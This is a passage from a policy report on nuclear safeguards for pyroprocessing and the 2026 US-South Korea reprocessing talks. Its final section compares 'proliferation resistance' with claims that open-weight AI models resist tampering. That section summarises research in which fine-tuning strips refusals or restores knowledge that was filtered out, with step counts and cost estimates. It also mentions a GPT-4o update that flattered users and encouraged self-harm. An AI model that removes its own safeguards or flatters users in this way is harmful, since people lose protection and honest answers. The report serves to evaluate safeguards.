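Inspectors would need the loss to be a good deal larger than 10 kg before they could be confident of detecting it. Suppose they want to catch a real loss 95 per cent of the time, and to raise a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time when nothing is missing. If the 10 kg is one standard deviation and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the loss has to be about 3.3 times as large:

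3.3 × 10 kg = 33 kg, or about four significant quantities

To detect the loss of one significant quantity (8 kg) with the same confidence, they would have to reduce the uncertainty to about 2.4 kg, or 0.24 per cent of the year's plutonium.

More frequent checks make a sudden diversion easier to detect. About 83 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant in a month, and 1 per cent of that is only 0.8 kg. Slow diversion is harder to detect. If the monthly errors are random, they partly cancel out and amount to about 2.9 kg over a year, but an instrument that always reads 1 per cent too high would still produce an error of 10 kg. Each check also requires measuring the plutonium in the salt and equipment, which adds errors that this calculation leaves out.

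The same calculation applies to PUREX plants, and Lyman thought the IAEA was already having trouble meeting its goals at Rokkasho. Pyroprocessing plants would have an advantage if they were smaller, but less accurate measurements could cancel it out.

### Using curium to find plutonium

One proposed remedy makes use of the curium that causes the trouble:

1. Laboratory staff analyse samples of the incoming fuel to find the ratio of plutonium to curium-244.
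2. Inspectors count neutrons to find how much curium is in a container or vessel.
3. They multiply the amount of curium by the ratio to estimate the plutonium.

If the fuel contains 200 grams of plutonium for each gram of curium-244, for example, a container with 5 grams of curium-244 should hold 1 kg of plutonium. Uncertainties of 1 per cent in the ratio and 1 per cent in the neutron count would together give an uncertainty of about 1.4 per cent in the plutonium estimate, if the two errors were independent. Murphy (2016) says in the Los Alamos report *Report on Concepts & Approaches for SSBD for eCHEM* that accounting in KAERI's reference design for an engineering-scale plant is based on this method.

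The plutonium-to-curium ratio method works only if the two elements stay together in known proportions. *Investigations on the Pu to Cm-244 ratio method for Pu accountancy* tested this for the start of the process by simulating a typical fuel assembly divided into nine sections along its length and two across. The ratio varied within the assembly, but this did not undermine the method if inspectors sampled the fuel after operators had turned it into powder.

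The electrorefiner is a more serious problem. In *Application of a one-dimensional transient electrorefiner model to predict partitioning of plutonium*, Gonzalez, Hansen and colleagues (2015) used a computer model to show that the ratio of plutonium to curium was about a thousand times higher in the metal on the electrode than in the salt. They concluded that the method would be "ineffective" for safeguarding a pyroprocessing plant. If inspectors used the incoming fuel's ratio from the earlier example, they would mistake a kilogram of plutonium in that metal for about a gram.

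This was a simulation, and it may not apply to KAERI's liquid cadmium electrode, on which, according to Ryu, the transuranics deposit together. KAERI would still need measurements from its own process to show that the ratio holds. Inspectors could measure the ratio again in the finished product, but that would require the difficult laboratory sampling that the curium method is intended to reduce.

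### Watching the plant instead

The developers reply that inspectors do not have to rely so heavily on measuring plutonium. Fredrickson and Yoo explain that pyroprocessing plants track material through the design of the building and by monitoring the process. Cameras, seals and radiation detectors can cover the few ways out of the shielded, argon-filled rooms. The neutrons from curium, which complicate plutonium measurement, also make it harder to carry the mixture past a detector unnoticed. Working in batches, which Hannum had counted in pyroprocessing's favour, helps because inspectors can count and weigh baskets and ingots. At Idaho a basket holds about 14 kg of chopped fuel.

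Process monitoring can provide another check. In an electrorefiner, for example, 100 amperes flowing for an hour should move about 300 grams of uranium. If much less metal appears, inspectors can ask why. However, measuring the current does not show which metal moved, and an innocent fault could also cause a shortfall. Lafreniere's thesis, *Identification of Electrorefiner and Cathode Processing Failure Modes and Determination of Signature-Significance*, examines how the equipment can fail and which signals would matter for safeguards.

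Lyman accepted that the IAEA was using cameras and seals more, but pointed out that it still considered accountancy fundamental. If a camera fails or someone breaks a seal, inspectors may have to measure the material to find out whether any is missing. He said supporters had yet to show that the slightly less accessible product made up for poorer accounting. In a 2013 Harvard seminar, *Safeguards for Pyroprocessing Plants*, Heinonen described the safeguards that the IAEA and the Korean and US laboratories were developing as "yet untested".

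The most favourable academic study appeared near the end of the joint project. Woo, Chirayath and Fuhrmann (2020), in *Nuclear fuel reprocessing*, examined several ways a state might divert material from a pyroprocessing plant, then considered the plant's use together with a secret PUREX plant. They assumed a product containing equal amounts of uranium and transuranics, much more concentrated than Argonne's old figures implied. They thought satellite images and wide-area environmental sampling could reveal the secret plant. They also recommended resident inspectors, a dedicated fund for safeguards and international sanctions for misuse. They concluded that, with suitable technical and administrative measures, diversion could become "extremely difficult" and replacing PUREX with pyroprocessing could lower the risk of proliferation.

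Woo and colleagues make a reasonable case that a pyroprocessing plant could be inspected. But much of the protection they describe would come from inspectors, whom a state could expel if it chose to break out, and from other governments' willingness to impose sanctions. Their conclusion also assumes that a country will reprocess anyway. South Korea had no PUREX plant to replace, so for Washington the choice was between pyroprocessing and continued storage.

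## US recycling policy and the Korean talks since 2015

During the joint study, interest in recycling spent fuel revived in the United States itself. The country had about 94,000 tonnes of it, was adding about 2,000 tonnes a year and had nowhere to bury it, because the Obama administration had halted the Yucca Mountain repository in 2010. In 2022 the Department of Energy's research agency, ARPA-E, began funding work on cheaper recycling methods and better safeguards, as Leggett, Saunders and Thernstrom recount in *The Case for Commercial Recycling of Used Nuclear Fuel* (2026). By the time Seoul renewed its request in 2025, American companies were planning recycling plants.

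### The National Academies' findings in 2023

The National Academies' *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023), a chapter of a longer study of advanced reactors, found that fuel cycles which separate potentially weapons-usable material carry greater risks of proliferation and terrorism than the once-through cycle, in which uranium fuel is used once and buried. This is because the separated material would no longer be evenly mixed with highly radioactive fission products. The same reasoning applies to a mixture of plutonium, neptunium and americium as well as to pure plutonium.

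The committee added that separated materials could include weapons-usable elements other than plutonium and the usual forms of uranium. Inspectors would probably need new technology to detect diversion in time.

For plants on American soil, the committee was worried about theft by terrorists rather than proliferation by the host state, since the United States already has nuclear weapons. It recommended that the United States open new kinds of plant to the IAEA, so that the agency could test its inspection methods there before having to use them in other countries. It also wanted developers to give the IAEA design information early.

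Leggett and colleagues say the wider study found that one or more repositories could safely take all American spent fuel without recycling, and that recycling would not solve the waste problem, though more research was worthwhile. They accept the technical point but reply that the United States has failed for decades to open even one repository.

### Executive orders and planned plants

In May 2025 President Trump signed several executive orders intended to expand nuclear power. Executive Order 14302, "Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base", directed the energy secretary to recommend a national policy on spent fuel and to evaluate reprocessing and recycling, but it did not commit the government to a commercial plant. In April 2026 Leggett and colleagues wrote that the orders signalled "potential support" for recycling, but they still called for a clear policy statement like the one in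 Cheney's 2001 energy report.

Three American projects were at very different stages in 2026. The details of the company plans come from Orta's *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era* (2026), and those of the Idaho work from Leggett and colleagues.

| Project | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | Pyroprocess used fuel and dilute the recovered uranium to fuel advanced reactors | Operating at engineering scale |
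| Curio, with national laboratories | Develop its own recycling process, NuCycle | Laboratory demonstrations completed |
| Oklo, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Build a $1.68 billion commercial recycling plant | In design, with opening planned by the early 2030s |

Idaho's current work supplies uranium, so it provides little evidence of how a plant would handle a commercial flow of plutonium. Leggett and colleagues cite estimates of $0.5 billion to $1 billion for a plant treating 400 tonnes a year, based on conceptual designs and on costs at PRIDE, a South Korean test facility that does not use real spent fuel. Oklo's announced price exceeds that range, though its plant may differ in size and scope. A 400-tonne plant would treat only a fifth of what American reactors discharge each year, so the stock of spent fuel would keep growing.

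The economic case for recycling has improved but is still not strong. Etienne Pochon, who spent his career at France's atomic energy commission, estimates that at the June 2026 uranium price of $190 a kilogram, full recycling with fast reactors would make electricity 3 to 10 per cent more expensive than it would be with the once-through cycle. He thinks the two could cost the same if the uranium price roughly doubled (*Time for Nuclear Recycling?*, 2026). He has to assume what fast reactors would cost, because so few have run commercially.

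### Old claims and their current wording

Leggett directs fuel-cycle technology at Oklo and oversees the design of the Oak Ridge plant, so her paper with Saunders and Thernstrom is a good guide to what the industry wants to claim. They list "enhanced proliferation resistance" among recycling's benefits, but in their summary they claim only that new methods "need not increase the risk of proliferation". Their argument relies on recovering plutonium together with other elements and monitoring it almost continuously.

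They concede that someone could in theory process the mixture further to isolate the plutonium, but call theft or diversion "inefficient, technically complicated, and impractical", because anyone capable of it could probably get weapons material more easily in another way. This claim is far more modest than the department's 2003 claim for UREX and closer to the 1978 case for Civex.

Whether another way is easier depends on what the adversary already owns. A government with a pyroprocessing plant might find it easier to convert the plant, which the six laboratories had estimated would take a few weeks at most. Leggett and colleagues do not discuss that estimate. They cite no studies in their section on proliferation resistance, although the rest of the paper has many notes.

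They also argue that past proliferators "overwhelmingly" used means other than recycling. This claim depends on how they define recycling in their notes, as recovering material and making it into new fuel. They call recovery alone reprocessing. The claim is true of recycling in this narrow sense, but it gives little reassurance about reprocessing plants, because India's 1974 explosive used plutonium from reprocessing.

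Their other political argument is that American restraint has not discouraged other nuclear-weapon states from recycling. This is fair but limited, because the long dispute over whether other countries would follow the American example was mainly about those without nuclear weapons, such as South Korea. Leggett and colleagues want export controls on any competitive American technology, so they evidently do not regard its proliferation resistance as a reason to sell it freely.

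Pochon is sympathetic to recycling but more careful about the claim. He says COEX and UREX+ might hinder theft by terrorists, which would improve physical protection. Laboratory tests suggest that pyroprocessing separates elements less cleanly than PUREX, so it would be harder to use to produce pure plutonium. He considers this an important advantage, but writes that the "purported advantages" of the new methods need validation before countries adopt them widely.

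The main change since GNEP has been in the nuclear fuel market. Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted uranium supplies, and many advanced reactors need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, which is scarce. Recycled plutonium could replace some of this uranium. ARPA-E's work on monitoring may eventually produce evidence about safeguards. However, Leggett and colleagues offer nothing to counter the laboratories' 2009 findings on the effect of leaving plutonium mixed with other elements.

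### From "sensitive country" to presidential support

Washington's treatment of South Korea changed abruptly in the same period. Davenport (2025) reports in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* that the Biden administration's Department of Energy designated the country "sensitive" in December 2024, a label she describes as applying to states that pose a proliferation risk. President Yoon Suk Yeol, then facing impeachment for declaring martial law, had earlier suggested that South Korea might need nuclear weapons to deter the North.

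Scientific cooperation continued under the designation, but with additional checks on South Koreans' visits to US national laboratories and on joint work there. South Korea's foreign ministry attributed the designation to security problems at a laboratory rather than to the weapons debate. It was still awkward for South Korea, which had relied on Idaho National Laboratory for its experiments with real spent fuel.

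On 29 October 2025, Trump met Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, in South Korea. In a joint fact sheet of 13 November, the White House said that the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Davenport notes that Washington had until then refused such requests under a long-standing bipartisan policy.

In the fact sheet, the United States promised support but did not give consent. Any enrichment or reprocessing still had to be consistent with the 2015 agreement, and Lee's national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, said the next day that the governments would need further talks to adjust that agreement. They set no deadline. In the same document, the United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and offered to work on ways to obtain their fuel.

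South Korean advocates had long insisted that pyroprocessing was not reprocessing. Now both governments openly named reprocessing as the goal, so Seoul no longer needed to point to an impure product to explain why its request was different.

In January 2026 Seoul set up a team to prepare for the talks. Rim Kap-soo, the foreign ministry's representative for nuclear cooperation with the United States, led the team, which included officials from the ministries for science, energy and trade, the nuclear regulator, KAERI, the state nuclear utility and the institute that oversees safeguards. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026), the officials wanted standing approval for low-level enrichment and for reprocessing, instead of the existing requirement to seek US consent.

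The 2015 agreement already had a route for such requests, the joint commission, but Orta reports that it met in 2016, 2017 and 2018 and then stopped. By then, diplomats were trying to settle a dispute between the American company Westinghouse and South Korea's nuclear utility over who owned reactor technology.

### The talks of 2026

In March 2026 a senior State Department official told Congress that an interagency review was under way, with the department handling the possible supply of nuclear fuel. The delegations met in Seoul in June, led by Vice Foreign Minister Park Yoon-joo and Allison Hooker, the US under secretary of state for political affairs. Park Ji-won (2026), in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, describes the meeting as the start of formal negotiations. The two sides agreed to seek results promptly and to create a mechanism for checking progress, according to The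 Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026).

By mid-July, Yoo Shin-mo (2026) was reporting in *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건* that the working-level talks on enrichment and reprocessing were moving much more slowly than expected, even though everyone had known they would be difficult.

The civil nuclear agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed on 22 July attracted considerable attention in South Korea. It left open enrichment on Saudi territory, depending on a two-year joint feasibility study. Ellen Kim (2026) saw it as a guide to South Korea's prospects in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*.

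A possible concession to the Saudis was now encouraging South Korea, whereas Einhorn had warned in 2013 that consent for South Korea would encourage the Saudis to ask for the same.

The Saudi agreement was a weak precedent, however. The day after it was signed, Trump made it conditional on Saudi Arabia normalising relations with Israel, and in August Kim still called its future uncertain. The agreement also concerned enrichment, so it offered Seoul little help with reprocessing. Kim advised South Korea to stress how it differed from Saudi Arabia. South Korea had accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol in 2004, and she suggested that it offer to accept more inspection.

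In September the fuel-cycle question apparently became tied to investment. Kim Seon-min (2026), in *272조 대미 투자, 막판에 발목 잡은 '원전'...한미 협상 왜 늦어지나*, reported that the governments had postponed a $200 billion investment agreement partly because they disagreed over reactor designs and whether South Korea would join a pyroprocessing project. Washington reportedly wanted to link reprocessing to South Korean investment in the United States. This single press report about private negotiations needs confirmation, but if it is right, US officials were treating pyroprocessing as a business proposal.

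At a background briefing in Seoul on 29 October, a US official said he saw "opportunities for collaboration" on enrichment and reprocessing and mentioned the two countries' long joint studies. He also said there were "a lot of issues" to work through and that cooperation would require further discussions under the 123 agreement. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea* does not report him promising consent or saying that pyroprocessing was safer than PUREX.

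A news report the next day quoted a senior South Korean presidential official as saying that the follow-up security talks remained on hold. Park Ji-won (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*, attributes the delay to the complexity of the fuel-cycle request and to a dispute over Coupang, a US-listed online retailer that South Korean regulators had fined. The two governments had also quarrelled over intelligence. Washington had restricted some of what it shared because South Korea's unification minister had publicly named a suspected North Korean enrichment site.

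Lee replaced the unification minister and the intelligence chief on 23 November and nominated a new foreign minister. The Korea Times' *Lee's new security team faces strains with US, tensions with North Korea* (2026) quotes a former vice defence minister who thought poor relations with Washington had prompted the changes.

By the beginning of December the talks had made no progress since June. South Korea's ambassador to Washington, Kang Kyung-wha, hoped a meeting between Lee and Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December would revive them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Washington's response to Cabinet reshuffle restrained but positive, Seoul’s U.S. envoy says* also quotes a senior South Korean diplomat who expected more difficulty in Congress, where Democrats were about to take control of both chambers. He considered them much firmer than Republicans on non-proliferation.

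One of those Democrats was Edward Markey, by then a senator, who had questioned Bodman about self-protection in 2006. In January 2026, Orta cited him and three colleagues among the signs that the United States was reluctant to change its policy.

### Fuel, submarines, business and weapons

South Korea's official reason for wanting these rights is to secure its fuel supply. Its 26 reactors produce nearly 30 per cent of its electricity and run entirely on imported enriched uranium. Orta reports that 45 per cent of those imports came from Russia in 2024, the year the United States banned Russian uranium. South Korea therefore has a better supply-security argument for enrichment than it had in 2013, when Einhorn said it could buy fuel without trouble.

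South Korea can also diversify its supply of enriched uranium without building an enrichment plant. In February 2025 the state utility signed a ten-year contract with Centrus, an American enrichment company, and it later agreed to explore investing in Centrus's expansion. This would reduce dependence on Russia but increase dependence on the United States, which some South Koreans may want to escape.

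South Korea's main practical argument for reprocessing is still storage. Fuel supply is a weaker reason because the country has no fleet of fast reactors to use the plutonium. It had 19,110 tonnes of spent fuel in 2024, almost twice as much as in 2008, and the utility expects storage at its Kori and Hanbit sites to run out by the early 2030s.

The South Korean government has meanwhile taken up the alternative that critics of pyroprocessing recommended, storage and disposal of spent fuel. A law passed in February 2025 requires a central storage facility by 2050 and a permanent repository by 2060. The utility has hired companies to design dry casks and aims for regulatory approval in 2027. Local opposition could also delay these plans.

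The submarines have made the talks more urgent and harder to follow. After the June meeting, a South Korean foreign ministry official said that both countries saw them as "an important alliance capability" (The Korea Times, *Korea, US agree nuclear subs would serve as key alliance capability*, 2026). But the submarines do not require South Korea to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Seoul has told the IAEA that it intends to import uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent and make the submarine fuel at home, a plan that does not involve plutonium.

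The 2015 agreement could not cover this fuel anyway, because it prohibits any military use. Orta concludes that the two countries need a separate legal arrangement for the submarines. South Korea must also reach an understanding with the IAEA under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, which allows a country to temporarily withdraw nuclear material from normal inspection for a permitted military use such as propulsion.

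The first technical consultation took place on 8 October 2026. According to Cho, in *US Backs IAEA Authority To Negotiate South Korean Submarine Safeguards*, China's ambassador to the IAEA objected in November that all the agency's members should have a say. Washington replied that the IAEA already had authority to negotiate. The fuel supplier was still undecided.

Commentators often confuse the two requests. Ellen Kim, for example, writes of a South Korean enrichment programme to support the submarines, which differs from the plan Seoul described to the IAEA. The confusion could hurt South Korea's civil request, because a government that asks for enrichment to supply power stations while negotiating to exempt naval fuel from inspection will face questions about whether the two programmes are separate.

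Washington has its own industrial reasons to be accommodating. The Trump administration wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050, and the US official who spoke in October called South Korean companies' participation "almost mandatory". South Korean companies already make reactor components for American projects, and the SK group is one of the largest investors in TerraPower, which is building a reactor in Wyoming.

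Orta suggests that South Korean firms could also take stakes in early American fuel projects. This would give them experience of recycling while leaving the plutonium in the United States, as US officials had preferred in 2008. Such investment would not clear South Korea's storage pools unless the United States also agreed to take the spent fuel.

The remaining motive, which Seoul does not give, is the option of building nuclear weapons quickly. Davenport describes an active debate in South Korea about whether the country should have them. Enrichment or reprocessing plants would shorten the time South Korea needed to build a weapon, and it already has ballistic missiles powerful enough to carry a nuclear warhead. President Lee is not calling for weapons, and support for a latent option among politicians or the public is not evidence that his officials are planning one. But a plant lasts for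 decades, and a later president might share Yoon's views on nuclear weapons.

US law would let Washington demand the return of American material if South Korea misused it. Davenport doubts that Washington could easily enforce such a demand, which might also come too late. North Korea has already used the issue for propaganda, accusing Washington of helping the South become a "quasi-nuclear weapons state".

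### Where the resistance claim still matters

Proliferation resistance was supposed to address the worry about a latent weapons option, but it hardly figures in the public record of the 2026 talks. The reported obstacles are trade, intelligence sharing, congressional opinion and the difficulty of the request as a whole. Even perfect evidence that pyroprocessing resists proliferation would settle only half of the request, because the request also covers enrichment, which offers a route to a bomb that needs no plutonium.

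Alliance politics helped South Korea in November 2025, when Trump supported in principle what American officials had refused for a decade, although no new technical finding justified the change. Since June 2026 alliance politics have worked against South Korea, and a fine on an online retailer seems to have delayed the talks more than any doubt about curium has.

The technical question could return if the governments ever negotiate the details. Davenport expects the United States to press for limits, and negotiators would then have to decide which method South Korea could use, at what scale and under what inspection. US officials might ask for an impure product, as they did in 2008. The modest advantage of such a product would be worth having, as long as nobody treated it as a substitute for the other limits.

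In the United States, the claim has a more immediate use in licensing. Leggett and colleagues explain that the Atomic Energy Act treats every recycling facility as a plutonium production plant, because the plants of the 1940s and 1950s made pure plutonium for weapons. They argue that new plants may not do so and "do not need to be licensed in the same manner", and they cite the REFUEL Act, a bill that would change the rules. The 2009 studies concluded that all the mixed products would still need the highest level of physical protection, so leaving the plutonium impure would not justify lighter security at an American plant, though there may be good reasons to update safety regulations from the 1940s and 1950s.

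## Claims of resistance in the release and export of AI models

The licensing argument asks for lighter rules on the strength of a small technical advantage. The nuclear record suggests a broader argument about how such an advantage can help to spread a dangerous capability:

1. Developers show that a new method is harder to misuse than an older one.
2. They or their backers call it "resistant" without saying against whom, or compared with what.
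3. Officials or companies use that description to justify wider access.
4. People who are later refused access cite the description in their own favour.

The history of mixed plutonium fits most of this pattern, but the order was different. US officials made their strongest claims six years before the laboratories reported a modest improvement. GNEP's founders used the claims to widen access only within the United States, which led to Lyman's dilemma, and Seoul relied on the same claims when it sought US consent.

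Some AI developers now claim that their models have safeguards that are hard to remove, so the argument can be tested outside the nuclear field. The parallel with reprocessing is this report's inference, not that of the AI researchers discussed below.

### What resistance means for an open-weight model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the model on text. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can screen questions and answers, ban users and correct faults. If a developer releases the weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can then switch off any filter outside the model and change the model itself by fine-tuning it (training it further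 on a smaller set of examples).

When a developer releases a model's weights, only safeguards built into the weights have a chance of surviving. Developers can train a finished model to refuse harmful requests or suppress what it knows, or they can filter dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removing it laborious. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of degree, like proliferation resistance, and a claim that a model is tamper-resistant means little unless it specifies the attacker's skill, data and budget.

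### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The best-known result for filtering comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on text from which they had removed documents about biology that could help an attacker. Their stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. They then tested the models with questions on harmless biology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

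The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on these questions and about as well on unrelated subjects. They resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on some 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences could withstand.

This is a real relative improvement, and O'Brien and colleagues state both the baseline and the attacker's effort. They also say that in absolute terms the effort is "not a very large amount", because anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands. Their own fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two specialised processors. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, the computing would cost:

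2 × 17 × $3 = $102

A leading model is many times larger and would cost more to fine-tune. Data may be a greater obstacle than computing. The biology documents came from a wider set of data and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to collect good material, but they did not establish how closely an attack's success depends on that effort.

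The result is also narrower than the phrase "tamper-resistant safeguards" in the paper's subtitle might suggest. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, and none of the defences withstood the hardest combined test. Filtering seemed to work for precise scientific knowledge but not for toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. The models were small and less capable than others of their size.

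Later researchers have mostly kept the qualifications that make the claim meaningful. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats the number of steps and tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) names the baseline but says that undoing filtering takes "orders of magnitude" more compute than undoing post-training safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues claimed only "over an order of magnitude", although the protein paper also cites a second study for the point.

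*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi 2026) reports a larger ratio from a newer method, which actively suppressed medical knowledge while training a model with 1 billion parameters. To match an unfiltered model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as when the model was protected by filtering alone. Nobody has shown that this factor would apply to the models in *Deep Ignorance*. If it did, the illustrative computing cost would rise from about $100 to about $2,000, which many attackers could still afford.

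### When other teams run the tests

Developers of post-training defences often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams test such defences, even the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions with special defences. It assumed an attacker with full access to the weights who could try 40 combinations of settings for each attack method. To exclude attacks that broke the model, it required the model to keep at least 90 per cent of its original score on a general knowledge test. In the worst case, every model scored above 0.74 for harmful answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is strong evidence against relying on trained refusals. It does not contradict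 *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues), which tested what models knew rather than whether they would refuse.

Filtering also failed in Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, whose developers left out data on viruses that infect humans. Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025), in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, report that researchers recovered the missing capability in 50 steps, using less than an hour on one processor. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), the paper behind their article, acknowledges that filtering has sometimes held up in language models. Whether a filter holds up evidently depends on the model and the subject, so developers cannot assume that success with one system will carry over to another.

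Some researchers both build these defences and criticise them. Casper, for example, helped lead *Deep Ignorance* and co-wrote *TamperBench*. This overlap makes the tests less independent than they look, but it may also help explain why the researchers are so frank about the limits of their own results.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI took a different approach before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that an attacker could remove the model's refusals and asked how dangerous it would then be. Their hypothetical attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

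Wallace and colleagues took the role of this attacker themselves, reducing refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero and training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It was still less capable overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It did slightly better than other open models on some biology tests, and the researchers concluded that its release might add a small amount of new biological capability. In outside tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1.

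OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High". Wallace and colleagues write that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". OpenAI was therefore using a safety finding to justify wider access, but it had named the adversary, the budget and the baselines. It also argued that the model would not reach "High" even without its safeguards, which is a much better argument than calling the model resistant.

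OpenAI was still judging its own product, and one of its baselines can move. A model released because it is only slightly more capable than existing open models becomes part of the baseline for the next release, so small increases in capability could add up to a large one. A developer facing objections could also point to what others had already released, much as Seoul pointed to Japan. This is an inference from OpenAI's method, and the company's fixed "High" threshold limits the problem as long as the company enforces it.

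Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

### Meta's "strong safeguards"

Meta's descriptions of its recent releases come closer to the vague language that caused trouble in the nuclear case. The company launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without releasing the weights (Fortune, 2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risks acceptable for "deployment within Meta AI", where the company could apply its own controls. In October, Meta released the weights of a version called Muse Spark Open. According to AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026), the company said it had integrated "strong safeguards". The news site Arab48, citing SiliconANGLE, reported that the model had received extra safety training for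 use outside Meta's services.

As reported, the phrase "strong safeguards" doesn't specify an adversary, budget or baseline, so nobody can compare it with the results for gpt-oss or the filtered models, though a launch announcement is a poor place to look for such detail. Meta does have a procedure for assessing open models. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that the company evaluated Muse Glimmer, a smaller model released in August, against its own safety framework.

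There is less evidence that Meta justified opening access by its safeguards. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's argument that a few companies should not control advanced AI. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wants open development to stay centred in the United States. Wang also said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed, partly for security, so the company evidently does not think safeguards make every model suitable for release.

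*Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, published by Transformer in November 2024, argued that Meta talked about safeguards on its earlier Llama models to deflect responsibility for releasing them, even though the company could not prevent misuse. This resembles Lyman's complaint that "proliferation-resistant" had become a brand. The article is right that Meta cannot control downloaded copies, but its account of the company's motives is opinion.

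The last part of the four-step argument has no direct equivalent here. South Korea needed American consent to pyroprocess, whereas anyone can download open weights without asking a government. Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes it.

### The American export programme

The US programme to export AI technology, which began with an executive order in July 2025, is not evidence that a resistance label has widened access. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026) describes the technology as "secure, full-stack", meaning packages that run from hardware to applications, but officials are offering security as a feature for the buyer. The White House order gives its purpose as extending American leadership in AI and reducing other countries' dependence on adversaries' technology. It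 does not base this policy on a claim that foreign users would find the technology hard to misuse. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) adds that the packages must comply with export controls.

### The value of partial resistance

Imperfect safeguards can still be useful. Businesses often fine-tune open models for ordinary work and may weaken the safeguards by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on unrelated encyclopaedia text, the post-training defence soon stopped working, but the models trained on filtered data did not regain the missing knowledge. Filtering also makes misuse harder for attackers with little money or expertise, much as plutonium in a bulkier form is harder to steal.

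Casper and colleagues credit open release with spreading research and power more widely, and say that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. CNA notes that businesses can get a cheaper system and more control over their data with open models, although running a large model takes considerable computing power and expertise.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can still get round the safeguards of even heavily protected closed models. It calls for more investment in tamper resistance, but describes the methods as early-stage and technically demanding. A fair assessment of an open model would compare it with closed models as people use them in practice.

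### Where the analogy fails

Every group that wants a plutonium bomb needs its own supply of plutonium, whereas copying an AI model costs almost nothing. Once one skilled person has removed a model's safeguards and posted the result, others can download it without repeating the work. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. The difficulty of an attack therefore protects the public only until someone succeeds and shares the result. In this respect, a modest gain in resistance is worth less for an AI model than for a reprocessing plant.

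A developer also cannot recall a model's weights once it has released them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss in this way. Casper and colleagues say that model was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month. A government, by contrast, can shut a reprocessing plant even after the plant has separated some plutonium.

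AI models also have no counterpart to the IAEA's inspectors, because no one can monitor every computer that holds a copy. Researchers are working on ways to identify a model and trace how people have modified it, but these would mainly help them understand its spread afterwards. Casper and colleagues also suggest releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch for misuse while they still control access.

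Claims of resistance are easier to check for open-weight AI models than for UREX+, because anyone with enough computing power can test such a model, whereas outsiders could not obtain the UREX+ product. Hossain and colleagues have published tools for testing open-weight models. Outsiders may therefore expose a false claim much sooner than critics of reprocessing could, but if they can begin testing only after release, the developer will no longer be able to withdraw the model.
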